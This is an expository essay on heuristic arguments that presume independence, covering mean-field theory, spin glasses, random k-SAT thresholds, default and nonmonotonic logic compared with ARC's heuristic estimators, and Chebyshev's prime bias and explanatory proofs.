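The theorem concerns an ever thinner gas in which each particle has a limited number of collisions, so it does not contradict the argument about life. It also does not cover dense fluids. According to Bodineau and colleagues, the more physically realistic case of particles with forces of unlimited range remains fully open.

### The mean-field estimate for a magnet

Neighboring atoms in a magnet never stop interacting, so assuming independence is much bolder for magnets. The Ising model places a spin, equal to +1 or −1, at every point of a grid. Two neighboring spins have energy −J if they are equal and +J if they differ. Aligning the spins therefore lowers the energy, while heat disorders them. The goal is to estimate the average spin m, called the magnetization. It is 0 above a critical temperature T_c, and below T_c most spins line up in the same direction.

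In d dimensions each spin has 2d neighbors, which makes d neighboring pairs per spin. The energy depends on the average product of two neighboring spins. The mean-field approximation, which Pierre Weiss used in an early form in 1907, presumes that the spins are independent, so that this average is m². A magnet at temperature T settles where its energy minus T times its entropy is lowest, if we measure temperature in units of energy. For independent spins with a small average m, the entropy per spin is about ln 2 − m²/2. The magnet therefore minimizes

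$$-dJm^2 - T\left(\ln 2 - \frac{m^2}{2}\right) = -T\ln 2 + \left(\frac{T}{2} - dJ\right)m^2$$

If T is above 2dJ, the minimum is at m = 0, but at lower T the spins can reduce the total by lining up. The mean-field estimate is therefore T_c = 2dJ.

We can also presume independence later in the calculation. A spin whose neighbors add up to S has an average value of tanh(JS/T). Treating only the neighbors as independent of one another and averaging over all their combinations gives a different estimate. On a line, for example, the two neighbors either cancel out or agree, and the condition becomes m = m tanh(2J/T). Since tanh(2J/T) is less than 1 at any temperature above zero, m must be 0.

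| Dimensions | T_c/J, all spins independent | T_c/J, only neighbors independent | T_c/J, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.09 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.07 | 4.51 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.06 | 6.68 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.05 | 8.78 |

The actual values for one and two dimensions are exact, because Ernst Ising solved the one-dimensional case in the 1920s and Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional case in 1944. The other values come from computer simulations.

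In one dimension, the mean-field estimate predicts a transition that does not exist. Reversing every spin beyond some point on the line adds energy 2J, however long the line is. A line of N spins has about N places for such a break, which adds about ln N to the entropy. At any temperature above zero, the entropy outweighs the added energy if the line is long enough, so breaks appear and destroy the alignment. In two dimensions, reversing a region adds energy in proportion to the length of its boundary, and at low temperatures large reversed regions are rare. Rudolf Peierls argued correctly in 1936 that magnets in higher dimensions do order, although Ising had concluded from the one-dimensional case that they would not.

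With more neighbors, each one matters less, and the relative error shrinks from 76% in two dimensions to 14% in five. If every spin interacts equally weakly with every other, the mean-field estimate becomes exact as the number of spins grows. The error also depends on the quantity being estimated. Well above the critical temperature, the estimate of m is exactly right, but the estimate of the energy is 0, which is wrong because neighbors still tend to agree. Just below the critical temperature, the mean-field magnetization grows as T_c − T to the power 1/2. The correct power in two dimensions is 1/8, and 1/2 is exact only in more than four dimensions. The steps of the mean-field calculation are identical in every dimension, so the calculation alone doesn't show where it is inaccurate.

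### A spin glass with negative entropy

In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a model for which a mean-field calculation ought to have worked. Each of its N spins interacts with every other, but the strength of each interaction is random, as often negative as positive, and typically about 1/√N in size. Positive interactions favor agreement between spins and negative ones favor disagreement, so no arrangement of the spins satisfies every interaction. Physicists call such disordered magnets spin glasses.

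The energy and entropy follow from the average of log Z, where Z adds up e^(−energy/T) over all 2^N arrangements. The logarithm makes this average difficult to compute, so Sherrington and Kirkpatrick used the replica method, which relies on the identity

$$\mathbb{E}[\log Z] = \lim_{n \to 0} \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z^n] - 1}{n}$$

When n is a whole number, Zⁿ describes n copies, or replicas, of the same glass, and its average is much easier to calculate. The method is to find a formula for whole numbers and then apply it as n approaches 0, without a proof that this is legitimate. The formula depends on the overlap between replicas, which measures how much their spins agree. Since the replicas are interchangeable, Sherrington and Kirkpatrick presumed that every pair has the same overlap.

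At low temperatures the result is impossible. The entropy per spin falls to −1/(2π), or about −0.16, at zero temperature, where the entropy of such a system is the logarithm of a number of arrangements and can't be negative. So the argument was wrong, but it wasn't clear where. One possible error was the order of the limits, since the calculation sends N to infinity before n goes to 0. In 1978 Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless showed that the solution with equal overlaps is unstable at low temperatures, which suggested that the error was in assuming symmetry between replicas.

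Giorgio Parisi repaired the solution in 1979 by dividing the replicas into groups, with a larger overlap within a group than between groups. One level of grouping raises the entropy at zero temperature from −0.16 to about −0.01. Dividing the groups again raises it to about −0.004, and with infinitely many levels it reaches 0. The estimate of the lowest energy per spin changes from −0.798 to −0.763. Physicists later worked out that the groups reflect the many separate states the glass has at low temperatures. Distant spins are nearly independent within one state but not across the whole mixture of states. Parisi's revision is therefore an example of Tao's advanced heuristic, which presumes independence only after holding fixed whatever causes the correlation.

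The proof came a quarter of a century later and used different methods. Francesco Guerra gradually transformed the glass into a simpler system with a known answer and showed that the relevant quantity can only change in one direction as this happens, which proved that Parisi's value is a bound. Michel Talagrand proved the matching bound in a paper published in 2006. Mathematicians have therefore confirmed the replica method's answer, but the method itself still has no rigorous justification, as Gamarnik (2026) notes in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*.

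### Thresholds for random satisfiability

Physicists then applied the same ideas to a problem from computer science. A random 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses. Each clause contains three randomly chosen variables and requires at least one of them to have a specified value, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Almost all such formulas have a solution when there are few clauses per variable, and almost none do when there are many. The problem is to find the ratio m/n at which this changes.

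A given assignment of values satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of solutions is 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ, which shrinks toward zero once m/n exceeds 5.19. This proves that formulas above 5.19 almost never have solutions, but 5.19 is too high as an estimate of the threshold. Just below it, most formulas have no solutions and a few have enormous numbers of them, so the average is misleading, as it was for sums of cubes.

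The cavity method gives a better estimate. It removes one variable and considers the variables that shared clauses with it. In a large random formula, any remaining paths between those variables are usually long, so the method treats the variables as independent. Putting the removed variable back gives an equation that the distribution must satisfy. In the 1990s, Monasson and Zecchina's *Statistical Mechanics of the Random K-SAT Model* used the replica method with equal overlaps, which makes a corresponding assumption. The paper recovered the known threshold of 1 for clauses of two variables, but found that the symmetry breaks down for three or more.

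As clauses accumulate, the solutions split into separate clusters, and variables far apart in the formula become correlated. *Belief Propagation on the random k-SAT model* (2020) contains a proof that this symmetry breaks before solutions disappear, about 0.19 clauses per variable earlier when clauses are long. The cavity method's revised version counts clusters instead of solutions, which corresponds to one level of Parisi's grouping. It places the threshold where the predicted number of clusters stops growing exponentially with n. For 3-SAT that is 4.267. For clauses of k variables, *The asymptotic k-SAT threshold* (2013) gives the prediction as

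$$2^k \ln 2 - \frac{1 + \ln 2}{2}$$

plus an error that vanishes as k grows, and proves it to that accuracy. Counting expected solutions gives a value half a clause per variable higher.

Ding, Sly and Sun then proved in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (2014) that the one-level prediction is exact for all sufficiently long clauses. The minimum length is unclear, but part of the proof as written requires clauses of at least 3,269 variables. For short clauses, mathematicians could not even show that a fixed threshold exists. Ehud Friedgut had proved in the 1990s that the change is sudden, but its location might still have drifted as n grew.

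Gaia Carenini settled this question in 2026. *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT* (Carenini, 2026) narrowed the range of ratios over which the change can occur, and soon afterward Carenini proved that a fixed threshold exists for every k from 3 upward. OpenAI published another proof, which its internal model had found. In October, *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) lowered the upper bound to within about 0.001 of the predicted value. The next month, *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (Achlioptas and Vorobyev, 2026) proved that the threshold never exceeds the one-level prediction for any k from 3 upward, which gives a bound of 4.26678 for 3-SAT.

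The lower bound is much weaker. The October paper cites a proof that the 3-SAT threshold is at least 3.52, so the true value could be well below the prediction. *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* (Panchenko, 2026) proves that a formula allowing any number of levels gives the correct threshold for every k from 3 upward. It is not yet known whether one level is always enough. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, one level gave a close answer but not the exact one.

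### How far the record can be trusted

The physicists' final answers have done very well, and proofs have confirmed Boltzmann's equation for dilute gases, Parisi's solution and the thresholds for long clauses. Their first answers did much worse. The mean-field estimate predicted a transition in a line of spins, which has none, and the first solution of the spin glass gave a negative entropy. The record therefore supports heuristic arguments that experts have spent years revising more than it supports first attempts. The revisions also required new ideas, such as Parisi's grouping of replicas, which was not an obvious correction.

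The confirmed cases are not a random sample either. Mathematicians spend decades on a proof mainly when physicists already trust the answer, often because simulations agree with it. Most of the successes also come from systems where assuming independence is reasonable. The same two particles in a dilute gas rarely collide twice, each interaction in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model is tiny, and random formulas have few short loops.

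A counterexample is an Ising magnet in which each spin gets its own weak random push, up or down. In 1975 Yoseph Imry and Shang-keng Ma compared the energy a region could gain by following its pushes with the energy needed to form its boundary, and concluded that a three-dimensional magnet would still order. In 1979 Parisi and Nicolas Sourlas gave a far more sophisticated argument that such a magnet behaves like an ordinary one with two fewer dimensions. This implied that the three-dimensional magnet would not order, since a line of spins does not. Physicists disagreed for years, until John Imbrie proved in 1984 that it does order at zero temperature, as Imry and Ma's simpler argument had implied. The sophisticated argument was wrong, even though Parisi found the correct solution of the spin glass in the same year he made it.

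## Birds, penguins and default rules in logic

From 1979 to 1984, physicists had two arguments that reached opposite conclusions about the same random magnet, and they had no agreed rule for weighing one against the other. Logicians and computer scientists were working on the general problem in the same years. They wanted exact rules for drawing conclusions from incomplete information and withdrawing them when more information arrives.

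Ordinary logical consequence never calls for a withdrawal. If a statement p follows from a set of premises Γ, it also follows from Γ together with any further premises Δ:

$$\text{if } \Gamma \vDash p, \text{ then } \Gamma \cup \Delta \vDash p$$

Logicians call this property monotonicity, and it is why a mathematician with a valid proof can ignore every later argument. Everyday reasoning lacks it. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will probably conclude that Tweety flies, and will drop the conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor point out in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* that the person's original premises remain true. Tweety is still a bird, and most birds still fly. Reasoning in which a new premise can cancel a conclusion is called nonmonotonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic*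 (2001) gives medical diagnosis and reliance on expert opinion as examples.

### Default rules and extensions

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. The journal version appeared in 1980. A default rule in Reiter's logic has a prerequisite, a justification and a consequent, in that order:

$$\frac{\text{bird}(x) \;:\; \text{flies}(x)}{\text{flies}(x)}$$

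If x is a bird, and "x flies" is consistent with everything else one accepts, one may conclude that x flies. Antoniou notes that the presumption of innocence has the same form. If x is accused, and "x is innocent" is consistent with everything else one accepts, one may conclude that x is innocent.

When the only fact is that Tweety is a bird, the rule applies and we conclude that Tweety flies. Now suppose the facts are that Tweety is a penguin, that all penguins are birds and that no penguin flies. Tweety is still a bird, but "Tweety flies" contradicts the facts, so the rule doesn't apply and we can no longer conclude that Tweety flies.

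"Everything else one accepts" includes the conclusions of other default rules, so Reiter had to define the final set of beliefs all at once. He called such a set an extension. An extension E contains the facts, every logical consequence of its own members, and the consequent of each default rule whose prerequisite belongs to E and whose justification is consistent with E. It contains only what the facts and these rules produce. Because the consistency test refers to E itself, one has to guess a set and then check that the rules reproduce it. Sometimes no set passes, as with a rule that has no prerequisite, the justification a and the consequent not-a. If the rule does not apply, a remains consistent, so the rule must apply, but then it contradicts its own justification. Reiter proved that this never happens when each rule's justification is the same as its consequent, as in the rule about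 birds.

Even well-behaved rules can have several extensions. The usual example is the Nixon diamond, which takes its name from the shape of its diagram. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists, and Republicans normally are not. Applying either rule blocks the other, so there is one extension in which Nixon is a pacifist and another in which he is not. A bold reasoner picks an extension and believes all of it. A cautious reasoner accepts only what every extension contains, and so has no opinion about Nixon's pacifism. (Logicians also say "credulous" and "skeptical".)

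The same problem arises with penguins if we weaken the fact that no penguin flies to a default, "penguins normally don't fly". There are then two extensions, and Tweety the penguin flies in one of them. People immediately see that the rule about penguins should take priority because it is more specific. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) formalizes that preference, but Reiter's logic does not include it. One can add "x is not a penguin" to the justification of the rule about birds, though whoever writes the rules then has to foresee the exceptions.

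John McCarthy's circumscription reaches similar conclusions in a different way. We write the rule that birds fly unless they are abnormal, and then consider only the situations with as little abnormality as possible. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that neither approach could predict the ending of a short story. Someone with a loaded gun waits a moment and then fires at a man. By default, loaded guns stay loaded and living people stay alive. The expected ending, in which the man dies, has one exception to these defaults. But so does an ending in which the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait and the man survives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the logics lacked information about causes. ARC's preferred kind of estimator would not face this puzzle. Christiano and colleagues compare it to working forward through a causal model,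 which would settle whether the gun is loaded before determining what happens to the man.

### Defeaters and attacks

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways to defeat an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, such as "Tweety is a penguin" when the conclusion is that Tweety flies. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion. If a wall looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes that reason, but isn't evidence that the wall is some other color, since red walls also look red under red lamps. Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* describes reasons that can be defeated as creating a presumption in favor of their conclusion, which is close to ARC's wording.

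Some arguments undercut themselves. Suppose Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, but his color vision becomes unreliable near pink elephants. If the elephant is pink, Robert's report is no reason to think so. Pollock held that we should reject such arguments and not let them defeat any others.

In 1995 Phan Minh Dung left out the contents of arguments altogether and kept only a graph of which argument attacks which. Here is a small one:

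- A: Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies.
- B: The label on the cage reads "penguin", so the rule about birds does not apply to Tweety.
- C: Someone mixed up the labels this morning.

$$C \rightarrow B \rightarrow A$$

A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks a member. The search for the most cautious acceptable set starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, which here is only C. C attacks B, the only attacker of A, so A can be added. Nothing else can be added, so the set is {C, A}. C has restored the conclusion that Tweety flies, even though C concerns only labels.

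The Nixon diamond becomes two arguments that attack each other. Because both are attacked, the cautious procedure accepts neither, while a bold reasoner can accept either one, since each forms an admissible set by itself. If three arguments form a ring in which each attacks the next, even a bold reasoner can accept none of them, because the only admissible set is the empty one. Dung's original graph also doesn't represent an argument's strength. An attack either succeeds completely or fails, though later authors added weights and probabilities.

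### Keeping conclusions when expected news arrives

By the late 1980s there were many nonmonotonic logics, and the main thing they had in common was a property they lacked. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor asked which properties they ought to have. With α ⇒ β standing for "if α, normally β", their central system has six rules:

| Rule | Given | Conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | nothing | α ⇒ α |
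| Left logical equivalence | α and β are equivalent, α ⇒ γ | β ⇒ γ |
| Right weakening | α logically implies β, γ ⇒ α | γ ⇒ β |
| Cut | α ⇒ β, (α and β) ⇒ γ | α ⇒ γ |
| Cautious monotony | α ⇒ β, α ⇒ γ | (α and β) ⇒ γ |
| Or | α ⇒ γ, β ⇒ γ | (α or β) ⇒ γ |

Cautious monotony is a weaker form of monotonicity. It lets new information overturn a conclusion only if the information was not already expected. In Kraus and colleagues' example, someone who expects rain tonight and expects a horse called Fireball to win tomorrow's race should still expect Fireball to win after learning that it has rained. Kraus and colleagues proved that the six rules describe exactly the reasoners who rank situations from more to less normal and believe whatever is true in the most normal situations compatible with their information.

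Default logic breaks two of these rules. If Smith is either Amish or a Quaker, and both groups are normally pacifists, we can't conclude in default logic that Smith is a pacifist, because neither prerequisite is established. Two default rules are enough to break cautious monotony. One lets us assume p outright, and the other lets us assume not-p whenever "p or q" holds. With no facts at all, only the first rule can apply. It gives us p, which implies "p or q", but the second rule still can't apply because not-p is inconsistent with p. So both p and "p or q" are conclusions. If we then add "p or q" as a fact, either rule can apply first and there are two extensions, so a cautious reasoner stops believing p after learning something it already believed.

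Numerical estimates do move when expected news arrives, and they should. The heuristic argument about Fermat's equation gave a 99.5% chance that no solution for fourth powers has a = 6. Checking that case confirmed the prediction, yet the estimate that some solution exists fell from 2.8% to 2.3%. The fall balances the small chance of finding a solution, which would have raised the estimate to 100%:

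$$0.995 \times 2.3\% + 0.005 \times 100\% \approx 2.8\%$$

The natural counterpart of cautious monotony for an estimate is that its revisions should average zero. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a related requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

### The lottery, and why estimating is different from accepting

If "normally" means "with a probability of at least 90%", cautious monotony fails. Suppose that it rains on 90 days out of 100, and that Fireball wins on 90 days, including all ten dry ones. Then Fireball wins on only 80 of the 90 rainy days, or 89%. Kraus and colleagues note that any such threshold also breaks the rule they call Cut.

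Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, shows the problem most simply. Exactly one of 1,000 tickets will win. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so anyone who accepts all statements at least that probable must accept that each ticket will lose. The six rules allow us to join these conclusions with "and", which implies that no ticket will win, even though we know that one will.

A heuristic estimator avoids the lottery paradox because it assigns each ticket a 1/1,000 probability of winning instead of concluding that the ticket will lose. Its estimate for a sum must equal the sum of its estimates, so its expected number of winners is 1. Its other estimates can still be wrong. If it treats the tickets as independent, it gives a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, that nobody wins. Adding the fact that the organizers always draw exactly one ticket lowers this probability to 0 and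 leaves the expected number of winners at 1.

Ernest Adams found a probabilistic reading that does satisfy the six rules. In his work, published in full in 1975, p ⇒ q means that the probability of q given p is extremely close to 1, with no fixed threshold. A conclusion follows if we can make it as probable as we like by making the premises probable enough. For example, suppose at least 99% of birds fly, 99% of penguins are birds and 99% of penguins don't fly. Then at least about 99% of the penguins that are birds don't fly. Since at most 1% of birds don't fly, penguins can make up at most about 1% of birds. This share shrinks to zero as all the percentages approach 100, so it follows that birds are normally not penguins, even though none of the premises states this.

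Adams's reading is safe but very weak, because the conclusion must hold for every probability distribution that fits the premises. For example, "birds fly" does not imply that red birds fly, since the red birds might all be among the exceptions. Like the estimator that takes the midpoint of proven bounds, Adams's reading includes no default assumption that two things are unrelated.

### Maximum entropy

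In 1993 Moisés Goldszmidt, Paul Morris and Judea Pearl supplied the missing presumption by choosing one distribution out of all those that fit the defaults. They took the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ p ln p, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability. Of the nonmonotonic systems described here, theirs comes closest to presuming independence. For any two uncertain quantities A and B,

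$$H(A, B) \le H(A) + H(B)$$

where H is the entropy, and the two sides are equal only when A and B are independent. If we know the probabilities of two events and nothing else, maximum entropy therefore multiplies them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the system with the defaults that Swedes are normally fair and normally tall. Jon is a short Swede. If each default has 1% exceptions and the exceptions are independent, then of 10,000 Swedes, 100 are short, 100 are dark, and only one is both. So 99 of the 100 short Swedes are fair, and under the system, it follows that Jon is too. Under Adams's reading, we can't conclude whether Jon is fair, because all the short Swedes might be dark.

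Suppose we replace the two defaults with a single one that has the same logical content, that Swedes are normally both tall and fair. This leaves one group of 100 exceptions, which maximum entropy divides evenly among the short and fair, the tall and dark, and the short and dark. Only half of the short Swedes are then fair, so the conclusion about Jon no longer follows. The mean-field estimates for a magnet were just as sensitive to how one set up the problem.

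The assumption that exceptions are independent can also be wrong. Birds normally fly, and they normally have strong forelimb muscles. If Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly, maximum entropy still implies that Tweety has strong forelimb muscles, even though weak ones may be the reason Tweety doesn't fly.

Christiano and colleagues themselves draw the connection with maximum entropy. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z is 0.9, and nobody has computed the covariance of X with Z. Setting it to 0 by default gives X − 2Y + Z a variance of −1.2, but a variance can't be negative. Maximum entropy sets the missing covariance to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the variance 0.42. They think this guess is quite likely right.

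### Defaults and heuristic estimators compared

ARC's papers say little about the rest of this tradition. Christiano and colleagues describe their subject as defeasible reasoning, but they do not cite Reiter, Pollock, Dung, or Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor. They discuss methods for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, including logical induction, but consider Tao's blog post the most similar earlier work. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), also names that post as perhaps the closest. ARC does not draw the parallels with default rules, defeaters and argument graphs.

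An argument that two events are related resembles an undercutting defeater, because it undermines the step of multiplying their separate probabilities. The person looking at the wall under the red lamp can stop having an opinion about its color, but an estimator has to output a number, so it needs a replacement for the old one. Christiano and colleagues therefore want it to abandon a good heuristic estimate only for an argument that both undermines an independence assumption and suggests an alternative, such as the observation that either x or x + 1 is even.

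Conflicting arguments show a larger difference. Christiano and colleagues take a network of points joined by one-way edges, each with a weight, and consider the round trips that visit every point once. The weight of a trip is the product of the weights along it, and the problem is to estimate the total for all trips. A naive estimate S₀ uses the average weight of all possible edges. A better one, S_out, uses the average weight of the edges leaving each point, and S_in does the same for the edges entering it. S_out and S_in can disagree badly even though neither contains a mistake. A bold default reasoner would choose one of them and a cautious one would give no answer. Christiano and colleagues presume independence once more and combine them, for positive weights, as

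$$\frac{S_{\text{in}} \times S_{\text{out}}}{S_0}$$

If S₀ is 100, S_out is 50 and S_in is 20, the result is 10. This is lower than both S_out and S_in because each estimate is a separate reason to expect less than 100.

This formula has a defeater too. When a few edges carry most of the weight, it can do much worse than S₀. The formula is derived by drawing edges at random, with heavier edges more likely, and estimating how often the draw has exactly one edge out of every point and exactly one edge into every point. Drawing the same edge twice violates both conditions, so they tend to fail together. Christiano and colleagues therefore presume independence only among draws without repeats, and they find that the corrected estimate is usually much better than either S_in or S_out. Dung's graphs have no equivalent of this kind of merging, in which both arguments are kept and contribute to the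 answer. But the new rule came from people studying this particular problem, and nobody has a general procedure that would have produced it.

Christiano and colleagues require an estimator to give the same answer when someone repeats or rearranges the arguments. Reiter's extensions do not depend on order either, although a bold reasoner who applies rules one at a time will reach a conclusion about Nixon that depends on which rule comes first. An estimator's answer can still depend on who selects the arguments, and even a fair debate may not prevent this. One example is the infinite sum of f(n)/n^{3/4}, where each f(n) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 otherwise. The sum is almost surely finite. Two debaters take turns revealing terms, one only those with f(n) = 2 and the other only those with f(n) = −1. Positive terms are rarer but larger. In round k the debaters add about 0.88/k^{3/4} and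 subtract about 0.74/k^{3/4}, so the estimate grows without bound even though every revealed term is correct. Christiano and colleagues think the problem is limited to badly behaved quantities, and say that it would call the whole project into question if it extended to ordinary ones.

Defeasible reasoning can require a lot of computation. To show that a statement does not follow classically from premises about true-or-false variables, one only needs an assignment of values that makes the premises true and the statement false, which is quick to check. To show that a cautious default reasoner should not accept the statement, one needs an extension without it, and checking that a set is an extension involves further questions about consistency that are themselves hard. In 1992 Georg Gottlob proved that cautious default reasoning is one level above classical consequence in the polynomial hierarchy,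 a standard ranking of hard problems. It is therefore strictly harder in the worst case unless the hierarchy collapses, which few experts expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when statements contain quantifiers, there is typically no program that would eventually list every default conclusion, although there is one for the theorems of classical logic.

Much of this computational difficulty comes from the consistency test, which requires a reasoner to check that nothing it accepts contradicts the default. A heuristic estimator has to be an efficient program, so it skips the test and presumes independence. Whoever supplies the arguments must do the hard work of looking for relations. The need for efficiency also limits how far ARC can rely on maximum entropy. If we know how every five of six variables behave together but not how all six do, maximum entropy gives a guess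 for the average product of all six, but Christiano and colleagues know of no way to approximate such guesses in polynomial time.

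## Chebyshev's bias and the difference between a reason and a coincidence

An estimator that presumes independence relies on someone noticing when a pattern needs a reason. The Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed such a pattern in 1853. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and he wrote in a letter that far more leave 3. Mathematicians later proved that the ratio of the two counts tends to 1, but that does not settle which count is usually larger. *Prime Number Races*, by Granville and Martin, gives the counts in this table. The last column, explained below, is half the number of odd primes whose squares are below x.

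| x | Remainder 3 | Remainder 1 | Lead | Half the squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 80 | 7 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 619 | 609 | 10 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 4,808 | 4,783 | 25 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 39,322 | 39,175 | 147 | 83.5 |

Remainder 1 first takes the lead at 26,861 and loses it at the next prime, 26,863, which leaves remainder 3. It next leads at 616,841. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that each remainder takes the lead infinitely often.

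Luck could almost explain this bias, but is much less likely to explain the similar bias for division by 3. If a coin flip decided each prime's remainder, remainder 3 would have about a 1.5% chance of reaching 26,861 without falling behind. For division by 3, remainder 2 does not fall behind until 608,981,813,029, and coin flips would produce a run that long about five times in a million. Among the 9,591 odd primes below 100,000, coin flips would also typically put one side ahead by about 98, but remainder 3 leads by only 25. So the primes split more evenly than coin flips would, and they still favor one side.

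### Squares of primes

The explanation starts from Bernhard Riemann's work of 1859, in which the natural quantity to count includes powers of primes. A prime counts as 1, the square of a prime as 1/2, the cube as 1/3, and so on. We should expect this weighted total to split evenly between numbers that leave remainder 1 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. But the square of an odd number 2m + 1 is 4m(m + 1) + 1, which always leaves remainder 1. The squares therefore add only to the remainder 1 total, and for the totals to balance, primes with remainder 3 must outnumber primes with remainder 1 by half the number of squares of primes. This predicts a lead of 32 below 100,000.

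The same reason applies to other divisors. The square of every prime except 3 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, and the square of every prime except 2 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. In both cases, the primes that leave remainder 1 usually lag behind. Most squares of primes end in 1 or 9, and primes with those endings usually lag behind primes that end in 3 or 7.

To see how reliable the prediction is, we need the rest of the formula. Let N₃(x) and N₁(x) be the two counts. Then

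$$\frac{N_3(x) - N_1(x)}{\sqrt{x}/\ln x} \approx 1 + 2\sum_{\gamma > 0} \frac{\sin(\gamma \ln x)}{\gamma}$$

The 1 comes from the squares. The rest is a sum of waves, one for each zero of the function L(s) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, and γ is the height of that zero in the complex plane. Each wave averages to zero as ln x grows. The smallest γ is about 6.02, so the largest wave can lower the total by at most 0.33, and the five largest together can lower it by about 0.91. Remainder 1 leads only when the waves add up to less than −1, which requires at least six of them to be near their lowest points at once.

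*Chebyshev's Bias* (Rubinstein and Sarnak, 1994) calculates how often that happens under two assumptions. The first is the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which puts all the relevant zeros on a single line. If some zeros lay off the line, their waves would grow with x and eventually become much larger than the 1. The second is that the heights γ are linearly independent, meaning that no γ is a sum of rational multiples of the others. The waves then line up no more often than independent random waves would, and remainder 3 leads 99.59% of the time. This percentage weights each x by 1/x. Without the weights, it does not converge, which contradicts a 1962 conjecture that it tends to 100%.

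Rubinstein and Sarnak's main argument for linear independence is that there is no reason to suspect any relation among the zeros. This applies the presumption of independence to waves instead of primes. The 99.59% is therefore a heuristic estimate, although the calculation behind it is a theorem.

### What the 2026 proof settles

The proof that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 removes the first assumption. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies only the original hypothesis, about the primes as a whole. Chebyshev's bias needs the generalized version. Rubinstein, who studied the bias in 1994, checked that version by machine, along with four other theorems.

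The formula with waves and the refutation of the 1962 conjecture no longer depend on an unproved hypothesis. The proof also completes a result from Hayani's *Chebyshev's Bias Without Linear Independence* (2025). If each prime p counts as 1/√p instead of 1, so that large primes matter less, remainder 3 leads for 100% of x in the limit, though there may be exceptions.

Linear independence remains unproved, and so does the figure of 99.59%. Without assuming linear independence, Rubinstein and Sarnak could not even show that the weighted percentage approaches a limit. The assumption is strong. According to *Sums of two squares are strongly biased towards quadratic residues* (2021), it implies that no zero is repeated and that none of the functions involved is zero at 1/2, which is itself a well-known conjecture.

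The proof also shows the difference between knowing that a statement is true and knowing why. It fills about 17 million lines of code. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had cut it to about 76,000 lines, and all six checking programs that Rubinstein ran accepted the shorter version. The proof has been harder for people to follow than for programs to check. Rubinstein's draft guide is 265 pages long and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists that week's results in decreasing order of how "digested" they were, and its title puts this one last.

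### Sixteen numbers on a calculator

Philosophers have tried to say what makes some proofs explanatory, and we can compare their answers on a small theorem. On a calculator the keys 1 to 9 form a square, with 7, 8, 9 in the top row and 1, 2, 3 in the bottom row. Typing the three digits of a row, column or diagonal in either direction and then in reverse gives a six-digit number, such as 123321 from the bottom row. All sixteen such numbers are multiples of 37. The philosopher Marc Lange took the example from the *Mathematical Gazette*, where it first appeared with the question of whether it was a coincidence.

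One proof is to divide each of the sixteen numbers by 37 and check that there is no remainder. For example, 123321 = 37 × 3333 and 456654 = 37 × 12342.

Another proof uses the fact that 1,000 = 27 × 37 + 1, so 123321 leaves the same remainder as 123 + 321 when divided by 37. For digits a, b and c, the sum is 101(a + c) + 20b. The digits on any line of the keypad are evenly spaced, so a + c = 2b and the sum is 222b, or 37 × 6b.

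In 1978 Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof depends on a characterizing property, which distinguishes the object of the theorem from others of its family. Changing the object should then change the theorem in a way the proof makes clear. The second proof passes this test. A number of the form abccba is a multiple of 37 only when b is halfway between a and c, so 159951 is a multiple and 124421 is not. In base eight, the same steps show that numbers with this pattern are multiples of 73. We learn nothing about other digits or bases by dividing sixteen numbers. But Steiner's test requires a choice of family, and it isn't always obvious what to vary.

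Philip Kitcher holds that proofs explain by unifying, which means deriving many results from few patterns of argument. The second proof also does well by this standard, because it covers every evenly spaced triple in every base. But "divide each number and look at the remainder" is also a single pattern, and it settles every finite question of this type. Kitcher excludes such patterns by requiring that they be stringent, so his account depends heavily on what "stringent" means. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu made a similar objection in 2008. They pointed out that a mechanical procedure decides every elementary statement about the real numbers, and that it unifies them without showing why any of them is true.

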